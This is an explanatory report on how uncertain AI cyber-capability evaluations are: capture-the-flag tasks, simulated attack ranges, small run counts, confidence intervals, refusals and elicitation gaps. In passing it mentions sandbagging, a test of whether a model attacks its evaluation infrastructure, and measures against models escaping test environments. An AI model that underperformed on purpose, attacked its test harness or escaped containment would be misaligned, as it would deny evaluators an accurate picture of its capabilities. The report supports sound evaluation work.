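# Uncertainty in dangerous-capability evaluations of AI systems on cyber tasks

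## What cyber capability tests measure and which decisions depend on them

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model could help people cause serious harm or cause it on its own. In cybersecurity, the tests are hacking tasks in which an evaluator (the model's developer, a government institute or an outside organisation) has the model try to break into a computer system and records how far it gets. AI companies use the results to decide whether to release a model, which customers may use its strongest hacking abilities, and what protections the model needs during training.

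The tasks have become harder as models have improved. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes how its testing has changed since 2023. Its staff first asked chatbots questions, then moved on to self-contained exercises, and now also build simulated company networks for models to attack.

### The main kinds of test

A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a self-contained hacking exercise. The model has to find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag. In an easy CTF, the target might be a small website with a faulty login page, and the flag might be in a file that only the administrator can open. AISI sorts its CTFs into four difficulty levels, from tasks for a technical non-expert to tasks for an expert.

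Exploit-development benchmarks start from a known software flaw, or vulnerability, and test whether a model can write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two such benchmarks, ExploitBench and a newer set that OpenAI assembled from 20 serious vulnerabilities in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For the V8 set, OpenAI reports how often the model's exploit succeeds in running code of the attacker's choosing.

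Both kinds of test isolate a skill. A real intrusion usually takes dozens of steps across many machines, and an attacker who is good at each step may still lose track of the overall attack. Evaluators therefore build cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attack needs many linked steps. "The Last Ones", a range from the AI Security Institute (AISI), imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps, from first survey to complete takeover. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take human specialists 20 hours. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) reports that the designers of a later range, Zero Energy, deliberately planted no route to compromise, so the model has to discover whether one exists.

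The tests closest to real attacks are expert-supervised attempts on real software in a laboratory. Specialists install a product that people use, turn on its protections and have the model look for unreported flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, covers such attempts on a browser and an operating system. These tests have no answer key because nobody knows beforehand which flaws exist, and a success gives the testers an attack that would work on other people's computers. OpenAI reported its findings to the software's maintainers and withheld the product names, detailed configurations and methods. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from using the card to check how well protected the targets were.

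### What happens in a run

A run is one attempt by a model at one task. The evaluator tells the model the goal and gives it tools, typically a command line on a computer inside the test environment. The model issues a command, reads the output, and chooses the next command until it reaches the goal, gives up, or uses up its budget. Evaluators usually set this budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. On its harder CTFs, AISI allows up to 50 million tokens per run and averages five runs per model. On The Last Ones, it allows up to 100 million.

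Software does most of the scoring. In a CTF, it compares the string the model submits with the correct flag, and in a range, it counts the completed steps. The evaluator can then combine several runs into one number in more than one way. For one of its test suites, Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, gave OpenAI both the number of challenges the model solved at least once and its average success rate. A model that solves a challenge in one run out of ten gets full credit for it on the first measure but scores 10% on the second.

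Evaluators often switch the safeguards off for these runs. A publicly released model refuses many hacking requests, and separate classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) block others. With those safeguards on, a failed run could mean that the model lacked the skill or only that it refused. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, therefore lists among good practices checking whether a low score reflects limited ability, a refusal, or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). Another reason to switch safeguards off is that they sometimes fail, and some customers get looser ones. OpenAI, for example, ran its V8 test with the access it gives to defensive security teams, not with the default settings.

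When evaluators disable a model's safeguards, the score no longer applies to the product that the public can use. AISI gives this warning with its Zero Energy results, for which it disabled the cyber safeguards. Evaluators need separate tests to find out whether the safeguards work.

### Who does the testing

Developers test their own models first and can do so during training, long before outsiders have access. They also have a commercial interest in the results, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies separate the people who assess a model from those who build it.

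AISI is a research organisation in the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Irregular is a private security laboratory. OpenAI lists three of Irregular's test suites. FrontierCyber has 226 challenges on finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, CyScenarioBench has ten long attack scenarios, and a set of 22 narrower "Atomic" challenges covers skills such as evading detection. METR, an independent non-profit, is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete without help.

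*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation work with other agencies on tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without a model. CTFs and ranges, as evaluators commonly run them, do not make this comparison. The model works alone, so the score does not directly show how much a given human attacker would gain from using it.

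### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Test scores affect decisions through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that a developer defines in advance in its safety framework as requiring stronger safeguards. Not every model needs the full set of tests to determine whether it has reached a threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer can often clear a weaker model by showing that it scores below one already judged safe. Stronger models need closer testing, in which the developer may check for the specific skills that experts consider the bottleneck in an attack, or simulate a large part of the attack from end to end.

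OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. Both concern "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI names two ways of doing this: automating whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets", or automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". The idea is that attacks of a familiar sort become cheaper and more numerous. Critical is for a threat without ready precedent, and a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

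- Equipped with tools, it can find flaws and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems", and can do this "without human intervention". (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, so no fix exists.)
- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person has given it nothing more than a high-level goal.

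For a High model, OpenAI requires security controls, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against unwanted behaviour by the model itself before large-scale use within the company. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whatever the release plans, and it commits in the 2025 text to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process.

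A test score alone cannot settle whether a model meets these definitions, because several of their words need judgement. The definitions give no number for "many", so one reader might accept two products, such as a browser and an operating system, while another could reasonably ask for ten. "Hardened" means roughly that a system has current security protections, but some systems are better protected than others, and the definitions do not say what separates the "reasonably hardened" targets of the High level from the "hardened" ones of the Critical level. "Novel" is perhaps the hardest to judge. OpenAI's examples of novel operations involve previously unknown flaws or new ways of controlling compromised machines, but an attack that combines well-known techniques in an unusual order could be judged novel or not.

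Even "without human intervention" is open to interpretation. OpenAI paraphrases the threshold for a general audience as "without a person guiding each step". If an expert restarts a stalled attempt or points the model towards a promising component, the attempt meets the second wording but not the first.

OpenAI is actively using these definitions. It first placed a model, GPT-6 Astra, at Critical in September 2026, and its earlier models had reached High at most, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version of the framework, but the Critical level was still in use in November, when OpenAI assigned it to a specialised hacking model, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical'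 cybersecurity rating*. The framework also has some bearing on legal compliance, as OpenAI (2026) calls it the foundation of its approach in a document on how the company's practices align with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice.

### Capability, propensity and risk

The High and Critical levels describe capability, which is what a model can do when someone directs and equips it. Propensity is how often a model does something in given circumstances without being asked, and it can be low when capability is high, or the reverse. CSIS points out that a model can be dangerous because it obediently helps a criminal, and that a model may break its rules in a clumsy attempt to be useful without endangering anybody.

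The same set of tasks can measure either capability or propensity. ExploitGym is a cyber evaluation in which a model must develop exploits. OpenAI took ExploitGym's hardest tasks and gave the model an opportunity to attack the security infrastructure around the test instead of solving the problem. The share of assigned tasks that the model solves is evidence of its capability, and the share of runs in which it tries to attack the infrastructure is evidence of its propensity to do so. A very capable model might score zero on the second measure.

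Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm in the world, and it depends on much more than the model. CSIS describes a ladder that an attacker must climb to reach a harmful outcome. A state intelligence service already has most of the rungs (money, staff, infrastructure, access), while a novice has few, and a model can add some. The same capability may therefore give one attacker everything they still need and leave another far from being able to cause harm.

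OpenAI considers two ways Astra could lead to serious cyber harm. A malicious person could use the model, or the model could take a harmful action that nobody authorised. The model's capability matters in both cases, while its propensity to cause harm matters mainly in the second. The two cases also need different safeguards, because refusing a criminal's request does not prevent an attack that nobody requested. Before releasing a model, a company has to judge that the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place, is acceptable.

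### From runs to a risk level

Basing a decision on a set of runs requires several inferences, each dependent on the one before. Suppose a model has completed a cyber range in some of its runs. The evaluator first treats the share of successful runs as the model's success rate. But a model's actions vary between attempts at the same task, so the share observed after five or ten runs may be far from the rate that several hundred would show.

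An evaluator who infers a model's ability from its test score can underestimate or overestimate it. A model may fail because its budget was too small, its tools were poor, or it refused or underperformed on purpose. The elicitation gap is the difference between what the model did in the test and what it could do under better conditions. A success can also mislead if the model saw the problem or its solution in training, which evaluators call contamination, or if it found a shortcut that bypasses the skill being tested. OpenAI built its V8 set from recently disclosed flaws because it was worried about contamination in the older benchmark.

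Even if a model's ability is real, it may not carry over from the test network to a live one. AISI notes that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools when it tested Mythos Preview, and that the model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI researchers quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* stress that a real attacker must also get into the network and then evade or outrun whoever is watching it. Leaving out these obstacles makes a range's results overstate the danger, while a tight token budget makes them understate it, so an evaluator cannot correct for both errors by adding one safety margin to the score.

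The final inference, from likely performance against real systems to a risk level, relies more on judgement than on measurement. Someone has to decide whether the systems the model can break are "many" and "hardened" enough to meet the threshold, and then whether the safeguards would stop the people most likely to misuse the model. The rating covers only capability, not how often people will attempt attacks with the model or how much damage a successful attack would do.

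## How much a small number of runs can show

AISI gives the strongest models it tests only about ten full-length runs each on "The Last Ones", its 32-step corporate network. With so few runs, sampling error, the gap between a model's observed success rate and its true one, is large.

### Three successes in ten, then six in ten

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, doing so in 3 of 10 runs when the AI Security Institute (AISI) first tested it. AISI later received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model, which finished in 6 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

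The observed success rate doubled, from 3 of 10 runs to 6 of 10, but each rate comes from only ten runs. If the first checkpoint's true success rate were only 7%, it would still succeed in three or more of ten runs about once in every forty repeats of the experiment. If its true rate were 65%, it would succeed in three or fewer runs about equally rarely. Statisticians treat the rates between these two limits as compatible with the data and call the range an exact 95% interval. The interval is about 7 to 65% for 3 of 10 and about 26 to 88% for 6 of 10.

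Fisher's exact test compares the two results. Nine runs succeeded across the two sets of ten. If the two checkpoints were equally able, those nine successes would split at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time by chance (p ≈ 0.37), so the counts alone do not establish an improvement.

These counts do not show that the model stayed the same, either. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) find Fisher's test too cautious with small samples. In *Position*, a paper on error bars for small tests, they recommend a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely and then updates on the runs. With these counts, it gives a probability of about 90% that the newer checkpoint has the higher rate. The newer checkpoint also finished AISI's industrial control range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs, which is some further evidence of improvement because the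 earlier one had never finished it. An evaluator choosing safeguards could reasonably act on this evidence, but would be mistaken to tell readers that the success rate had doubled. AISI would need nearly 50 runs of each checkpoint to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60% with Fisher's test.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's result for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, as 2 successes in 10 runs on The Last Ones, but AISI's later post gives 3 in 10. AISI attributes Mythos Preview's new score to the newer checkpoint but gives no reason for the change in GPT-5.5's. If AISI ran ten fresh attempts, a reader could pool the two sets into 5 of 20, which narrows the interval to about 9 to 49%. If AISI rescored the original ten, the change adds no evidence about the model but raises the question of what AISI counts as finishing.

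### What the step counts add

Counting only completed runs treats an attack that stalled one step from the end the same as one that stalled at the start, so AISI also reports the average number of steps completed. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 in its first test. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. Since a finished run has 32 steps, Mythos Preview's seven unfinished runs must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Roughly four-fifths of its lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three completed runs. GPT-5.5 also averaged around 22 steps, so the difference between its 2 completions and Mythos Preview's 3 looks even less meaningful.

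Step counts use more of the data, but ten runs of 32 steps do not give 320 independent observations, because the steps come largely in sequence and a model that gets stuck on one may never attempt those after it. The steps also vary in difficulty, so a gain of two steps may be trivial in one part of the network and impressive in another.

AISI plots the average with a shaded band from the worst run to the best. The band shows how erratic a model is. Erratic results seem to be common on such networks, as *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tests AI systems on several ranges, also reports instability across repeated runs. The band is not a confidence interval, which generally narrows as runs accumulate, because each additional run can only widen the band or leave it unchanged.

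### When every run fails or every run succeeds

A model that fails all ten attempts at a task may still be capable of it. With a true success rate of 26%, it would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, so 0 of 10 is compatible with any rate up to about 26%. This limit is one-sided, with the whole 5% risk of error on the high side, while the usual two-sided interval puts 2.5% on each side and reaches 31%. To bring the one-sided limit below 5%, an evaluator would need 59 failures in a row.

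The same arithmetic applies to perfect scores. On AISI's Zero Energy range, GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its runs, which supports a success rate above about 74% (two-sided). GPT-6 Astra finished 11 of 11, but Mathur reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut a twelfth run short. The lower limit is about 72% if that run is excluded and about 62% if it is counted as a failure.

| Successful runs | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval (two-sided) |
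|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–31% |
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 3–56% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% |
| 11 of 12 | 92% | 62–100% |
| 11 of 11 | 100% | 72–100% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 74–100% |

Evaluators can fairly exclude an interrupted run if the interruption had nothing to do with how the run was going. They need to check this in hacking tests, because a model can crash the machines it is attacking, and discarding those runs would remove some of its failures. The safest practice is to set the exclusion rule before testing and publish the result with and without the excluded runs.

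The standard textbook formula for a confidence interval is badly wrong when the observed success rate is at or near 0 or 1 and there are few runs. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. The formula estimates the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of runs, and extends the interval 1.96 standard errors on either side of p. When p is 0 or 1, the estimated standard error is zero, so 0 successes in 10 runs gives an interval of zero width at 0%. With 1 success in 10, the interval extends below zero.

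Bowyer and colleagues checked how often such intervals contain the true rate by simulating 80,000 small tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and known success rates. Even at 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller tests. They recommend Bayesian intervals or an older method, the Wilson interval, which gives about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 runs. Exact intervals, like those in the table, are somewhat wider than they need to be, which seems tolerable for a safety test. Ten runs give an imprecise estimate with any of these methods.

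### Why more runs do not replace more tasks

If AISI ran The Last Ones a thousand times, it would know a model's success rate on it very accurately, but it would still have tested the model on only one network. Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes between two measures. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of test items, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the similar items that might have been in the set. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate, and *New Report*, NIST's summary of the guidance, points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

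The intervals in the table above describe only the first kind of accuracy, for a single range. The results on Cooling Tower show how much a success rate can depend on the range, since the earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint could finish one range but not the other.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that shows what repetition can achieve. Suppose a test has n tasks and the model attempts each one K times. The variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is then

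(B + W/K) / n

where B is the variation in success rates between tasks and W is the average variation between runs of the same task. More runs shrink only W/K, while more tasks shrink everything. Miller works through a case in which task difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. There, W is twice B. Five runs per task cut the variance by 53% compared with a single run, and even an unlimited number would cut it by only 67%. Doubling the number of tasks, by contrast, would halve whatever variance remained.

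AISI's set of self-contained hacking tasks includes only six that would take a human expert eight hours or more, and AISI reports that Mythos Preview solved all six every time. More runs on those six would add almost no information. AISI needs more long tasks, and it notes that a larger sample might be easier or harder for the models.

### Comparing models on the same set of tasks

On AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. The Decoder describes the gap as within the margin of error but doesn't give the size of the margin. It also reports 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. All four percentages fit a total of 105 attempts for each model, which would be 21 tasks with five runs each. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72.

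If the 105 attempts are treated as independent, GPT-5.5's score has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points. But runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If all five runs of each task always had the same outcome, there would be only 21 independent observations, and the standard error would be about 9.9 points. The true figure lies between the two, and GPT-5.5's lead of 2.8 points over Mythos Preview is small compared with either. AISI reported a score of 73% for Mythos Preview in its first post, and that score has since changed by more than 2.8 points.

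A clustered standard error takes this into account by grouping related results into clusters and measuring how strongly the results in each cluster vary together. The size of the correction depends on the tasks. In real tests of Anthropic models, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one for DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 1.1 times for RACE-H, another reading test.

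Test problems that share a source can also form a cluster, though a less obvious one than repeated runs. In Qiu (2026), *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, the score on 100 school mathematics problems typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one draw of problems to another when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when they came from only ten templates. Programming tasks from the same software project resembled each other far less, so drawing them from few projects increased the variation less. OpenAI's set of 20 vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 component comes from one source in this sense. Qiu's results don't show whether V8 flaws are closer in similarity to problems from one template or to tasks from one software project. Until someone tests this, 20 flaws in V8 are weaker evidence about browsers in general than 20 flaws spread over several products.

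When two models attempt the same tasks, an evaluator can compare them more precisely without extra runs by taking the difference between their results on each task and averaging the differences. Tasks that are hard for both models then add less noise. Miller recommends this paired comparison wherever it is practical, but it requires results for each task, not just an average for each difficulty level.

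### Hierarchical models

Clustered standard errors need a fair number of clusters to be reliable. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, they were too small when the tests were small. Qiu tried a related method that resamples whole software projects to see how the score varies. When all 40 tasks came from one project, the method's intervals never contained the true score, because it could only resample that same project.

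AISI staff have developed a different method for sparse data. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, fit one statistical model to all the results at once and keep its levels (runs within tasks, tasks within subject areas) separate. A simple version for hacking tests would be

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b + c

where p is the chance that a run succeeds, a is an overall level, b depends on the AI model and c on the task. The logarithm keeps p between 0 and 1 whatever the other terms are. The method treats the values of c as draws from a common distribution and estimates how widely they spread.

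If an AI system solves a task in two runs out of two, a separate estimate of its success rate on that task would be 100%. A hierarchical model pulls the estimate towards the system's performance on similar tasks, and pulls it more strongly when there are fewer runs. The HiBayES paper presents this effect, known as partial pooling, as a way to get stable estimates from fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

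Because the method is Bayesian, it also gives probabilities that are easier to use near a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a safety framework in which a score of 25% raises concern, and observe that few people would call 24.9% harmless and 25.1% dangerous. If the threshold were 25% on The Last Ones, 2 successes in 10 runs would give a 46% probability that the true rate is above it, and 3 in 10 would give 71%, assuming no prior information. The unexplained extra success for GPT-5.5 would therefore move its true rate from probably below the threshold to probably above it.

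The evidence for hierarchical models is encouraging but incomplete. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared them with three simpler methods on a benchmark of agent tasks and found their estimates the most stable as the amount of data changed. One hierarchical estimate was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the same estimate from resampling clusters. But a stable estimate isn't necessarily accurate, because a prior assumption can be what keeps it stable. NIST's guidance reports that a closely related type of statistical model gave narrower intervals in a study of 22 language models on three question-and-answer benchmarks, with the caveat that this gain depends on additional assumptions about the data.

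Those assumptions matter most in the tests that come closest to real attacks. With only one or two ranges, the data contain almost no information about how much ranges differ, so the evaluator's prior assumption largely determines the answer. *evalstats*, a software package described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Cyber tests rarely have 15 realistic ranges, so that cutoff would usually leave them with no estimate. A hierarchical model with published assumptions seems better than no estimate, provided that the evaluator shows how the answer changes under different assumptions.

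### One try or several

If a model succeeds on 30% of single tries, the chance of at least one success for an attacker who can make ten independent tries is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. At the bottom of Mythos Preview's interval, a rate of about 7%, the chance is still about 50%. A model that scored 0 of 10 in testing could have a true success rate of 26%, which would give a 95% chance of at least one success in ten new tries.

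Evaluators report three measures that are easy to confuse. Pass@1 is the chance that a single run of a task succeeds. Mean success is the average of pass@1 over all the tasks in a set. Pass@k is the chance that an attacker with k attempts succeeds at a task at least once.

An evaluator has to calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results, because calculating it from mean success can overstate it. Suppose a model solves one task 60% of the time and can never solve another. Its mean success is 30%, and the calculation above would give 97% for ten tries. In fact, the model will almost certainly solve the first task within ten tries and will never solve the second, so the average is about 50%.

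Pass@k is also a crude measure with few runs, since one success in ten runs gets the same full credit as nine. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue that rankings based on it are often unstable with few trials, and propose Bayesian estimates of the success rate instead. In Qiu's mathematics tests, a correction that worked well for single tries failed for the chance of at least one success in 16 tries. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 76% of the time when the problems came from ten templates.

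The right measure depends on whether the attacker can retry. Pass@k suits someone looking for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer, because they need only one success and can try as often as they can pay for. If the attacker has one chance at a network before its owners notice, pass@1 is the better measure. Many cases fall in between, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders or lead them to fix the weakness. Retries may also fail for the same reason as the first attempt, in which case the formula for independent attempts overstates the chance of eventual success.

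### What current cyber reports disclose

AISI is fairly open about the number of runs. In its Mythos Preview post, it reports an average of five runs on the capture-the-flag tasks for models from GPT-5 onwards, and ten for some earlier models. For The Last Ones, it gives the number of successes, the average steps and the min–max band, but no confidence interval for the success rate. According to the captions, some points on the same curve are based on different numbers of runs. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, had 15 runs with small token budgets and only five with the largest. In a separate comparison of open and closed models, AISI reports using 70 tasks with five attempts each, and gives the token limit per attempt.

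AISI treats uncertainty most carefully in its estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete. It redraws tasks and runs from its results 1,000 times, which captures variation between tasks and between runs, and plots the middle 50% and 95% of the estimates. AISI warns that the ranges for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 extend very far upward because the two models solve nearly all its longest tasks. When AISI repeated the analysis leaving out one AI model at a time, the estimated doubling time for task length before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

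For most readers, the best addition would be a table listing how many runs each task had and how many succeeded. Outsiders could then calculate clustered standard errors, paired comparisons and any version of pass@k. The tasks could be listed by code number so the table would reveal nothing about how to solve them.

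## What a failed test can rule out

When a model fails to take over a test network, developers and evaluators often take some reassurance that it probably could not take over a real one. That inference depends on why the model failed. Extra runs make the measured success rate more precise, but they do not reveal the cause of the failure. If a fault in the test network blocks every attempt, the measured success rate will be zero whether evaluators do ten runs or a hundred.

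The step from "the model failed" to "the model lacks the ability" depends on four premises:

- The task was solvable in the environment the evaluator built.
- The evaluator elicited the model well, with enough budget, suitable tools and no refusals in the way.
- The model tried to succeed.
- The task stands for the danger in question, so a model with the dangerous ability would pass it.

If any of these assumptions is false, the model may have the ability anyway. For this reason, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a failed test sets no upper limit on what a model can do, although a success proves that it can do at least that much. OpenAI accepts the point in its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, where it calls its results a "lower bound" because further training, longer runs or different tools could bring out more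 ability than its testers saw.

### Unsolvable tasks and faulty scoring

Evaluators sometimes discover afterwards that nobody could have solved a task. OpenAI stopped using OPQA, an older test of whether models can help with AI research, after a review found that some of its problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions. It also revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark because of a misconfiguration.

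Scoring software can record a success as a failure. SEC-bench Pro contains 183 known flaws in two browser JavaScript engines. The model has to trigger a flaw, and the grader checks that the flaw lies in the right source files. OpenAI found that the public grader did this inaccurately, which limited the score that even a perfect model could reach. ExploitGym deliberately gives no partial credit, and no credit to a model that breaks into the target through a flaw other than the intended one. Requiring the intended flaw keeps the benchmark focused on one skill, but an attacker could use either flaw.

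The simplest way to show that a task is solvable is to find someone who has solved it. Sandbox Bench is a set of 22 hacking challenges that OpenAI modelled on software it uses internally. GPT-6 Astra broke 10 of the targets, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke one. At least nine of Sol's failures were on targets that Astra could break, so they are fairly good evidence about Sol's ability. For the targets that neither model broke, the evaluator needs a working solution from another source to show that they are solvable.

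When a model searches a real product for unreported flaws, there is no known solution to show that the task can be done. The product may have no flaw that anyone could find with current methods. A failure is then reassuring about that product, but it is weak evidence of how the model would do against another.

### Tools, time and tokens

The best-known elicitation gap in hacking tests dates from 2024. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (flaws that let a program write past the end of its allotted memory) in CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of software flaws. Project Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and organises its work. With it, the model exploited 71% of the overflows in a single attempt and 100% over several, according to Barnett and Thiergart.

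Barnett and Thiergart thought that later models might depend less on special scaffolds, though they called this very uncertain. Time and parallel work certainly still matter. In one of OpenAI's supervised tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked a widely used browser with the company's standard coding software, web access and up to 64 subagents, which are additional instances of the model that work on parts of the problem. It produced its first working attack after 29 hours. Had the testers stopped after a day, they would have recorded a failure. (That first attack was on a build without some of the usual protections, and the model needed another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release.)

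Security measures for a test can also take away useful tools. OpenAI ran ExploitGym offline and prevented the model from installing software during a run, which made it harder for the model to cheat or escape the test environment. A real attacker would have internet access and any software they wanted. The precautions are well justified, but they are one more reason to treat a failed run as a lower bound on what the model can do.

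The token budget is easier to study, because an evaluator can record how far a model has got at each level of token use. The AI Security Institute (AISI) does this on The Last Ones by plotting the average number of completed steps against the tokens used. It found that models continued to make progress across the budgets it tried. Mythos Preview was still making progress at the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expects that it would have got further with more.

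If a model's performance is still rising at the token limit, the evaluator has measured what the model can do with that many tokens, but not the most it can do. AISI ran two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, only up to 10 million tokens, so their failures on the range are weaker evidence of inability than failures at 100 million would be. A flat curve is more informative because it suggests that more tokens would not help, though a better tool still might.

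An evaluator cannot assume, however, that a rising line would keep rising with a larger budget. A model may complete several easy steps quickly and then stop at one it cannot do, and the average over ten runs can rise when only two of them are still advancing. The direct way to check is to give a few runs a much larger budget.

Attackers may be willing to pay for a larger token budget. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) gives the price of GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, 100 million tokens would cost at most $4,000, and a run ten times as long would cost at most $40,000. A criminal group that expected a large ransom could afford the longer run, and a state certainly could. The public version of the model would refuse much of the work, so these figures indicate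 only the scale of the cost.

### Refusals

Evaluators can correct a score for refusals in several ways, and their choice can decide whether it falls above or below a threshold.

The clearest figures come from biology, where GPT-6 Astra refused often. In a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, it scored 63%, well below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. When OpenAI counted every refusal and evasive answer as a success, the score rose to 90%, a cautious upper limit for that test. Those percentages fit 38 correct answers and 16 refusals, including evasive answers. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, leaves refused questions out of its scores, which would give 38 out of 44 here, or 86%. Leaving them out means assuming that the model would have done as well on them as on the questions it answered, which may be wrong if the refused questions were harder.

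Another method is to test a helpful-only version of the model, which has little or no training to refuse. Evaluators then don't have to guess whether refusals lowered the score, but the helpful-only version doesn't always score higher. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, OpenAI's helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40. On a test of how well viruses enter cells, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary one 0.42. OpenAI reports the higher figure for the protein test, which is sensible if the aim is to find out what the model can do.

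On cyber tasks, refusals can make a stronger model look weaker. Infobae reports that OpenAI tightened the default restrictions on GPT-6.2 Astra and admits that it is less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Yet in OpenAI's test on recent flaws in Chrome and its V8 component, the newer model ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for the older one. An outside evaluator with access only to the default settings could easily conclude that the ability had declined.

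### Cooling Tower and the wrong obstacle

The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of Cooling Tower, an industrial control range. The AI Security Institute warned that this failure did not necessarily mean the model was weak at attacking industrial systems.

A test of several linked steps can measure skill at a late step only in runs that reach it. If no run reaches the industrial equipment, the range has not tested the model's skill with it, and the result should not change an evaluator's estimate of that skill. The evaluator could test it by starting some runs beyond the IT sections, with the access a successful intruder would have by then.

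The failure was better evidence about whether Mythos Preview could carry out the whole attack alone within its budget. An attacker with no skills would need the model to do that. A competent criminal group might get through the office network on its own and want help only with the unfamiliar industrial part, in which case the IT obstacle would be irrelevant.

The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview later finished the range, so the range was solvable. The first checkpoint may still have lacked the industrial skills, but it would have been wrong to conclude from its failure that such models were poor at industrial attacks.

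### How much a failure should change an estimate

An evaluator can use Bayes' rule to work out how much weight a failed test deserves. Suppose the evaluator thinks, before the test, that there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. Suppose also that a model with the ability would pass the test 60% of the time (the test's detection rate) and a model without it would always fail.

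Imagine 1,000 models in this position. About 300 have the ability, and 180 of those pass. The other 120 fail, as do all 700 models without the ability. Of the 820 failures, 120 come from models that have the ability, or about 15%. With a detection rate of 95%, only 15 of the 300 capable models fail, and 15 out of 715 is about 2%. In general, if p is the probability before the test and d is the detection rate, the probability that remains after a failure is

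p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

| Probability before the test | After failing a test that detects 60% | After failing a test that detects 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 15% | 2% |
| 80% | 62% | 17% |

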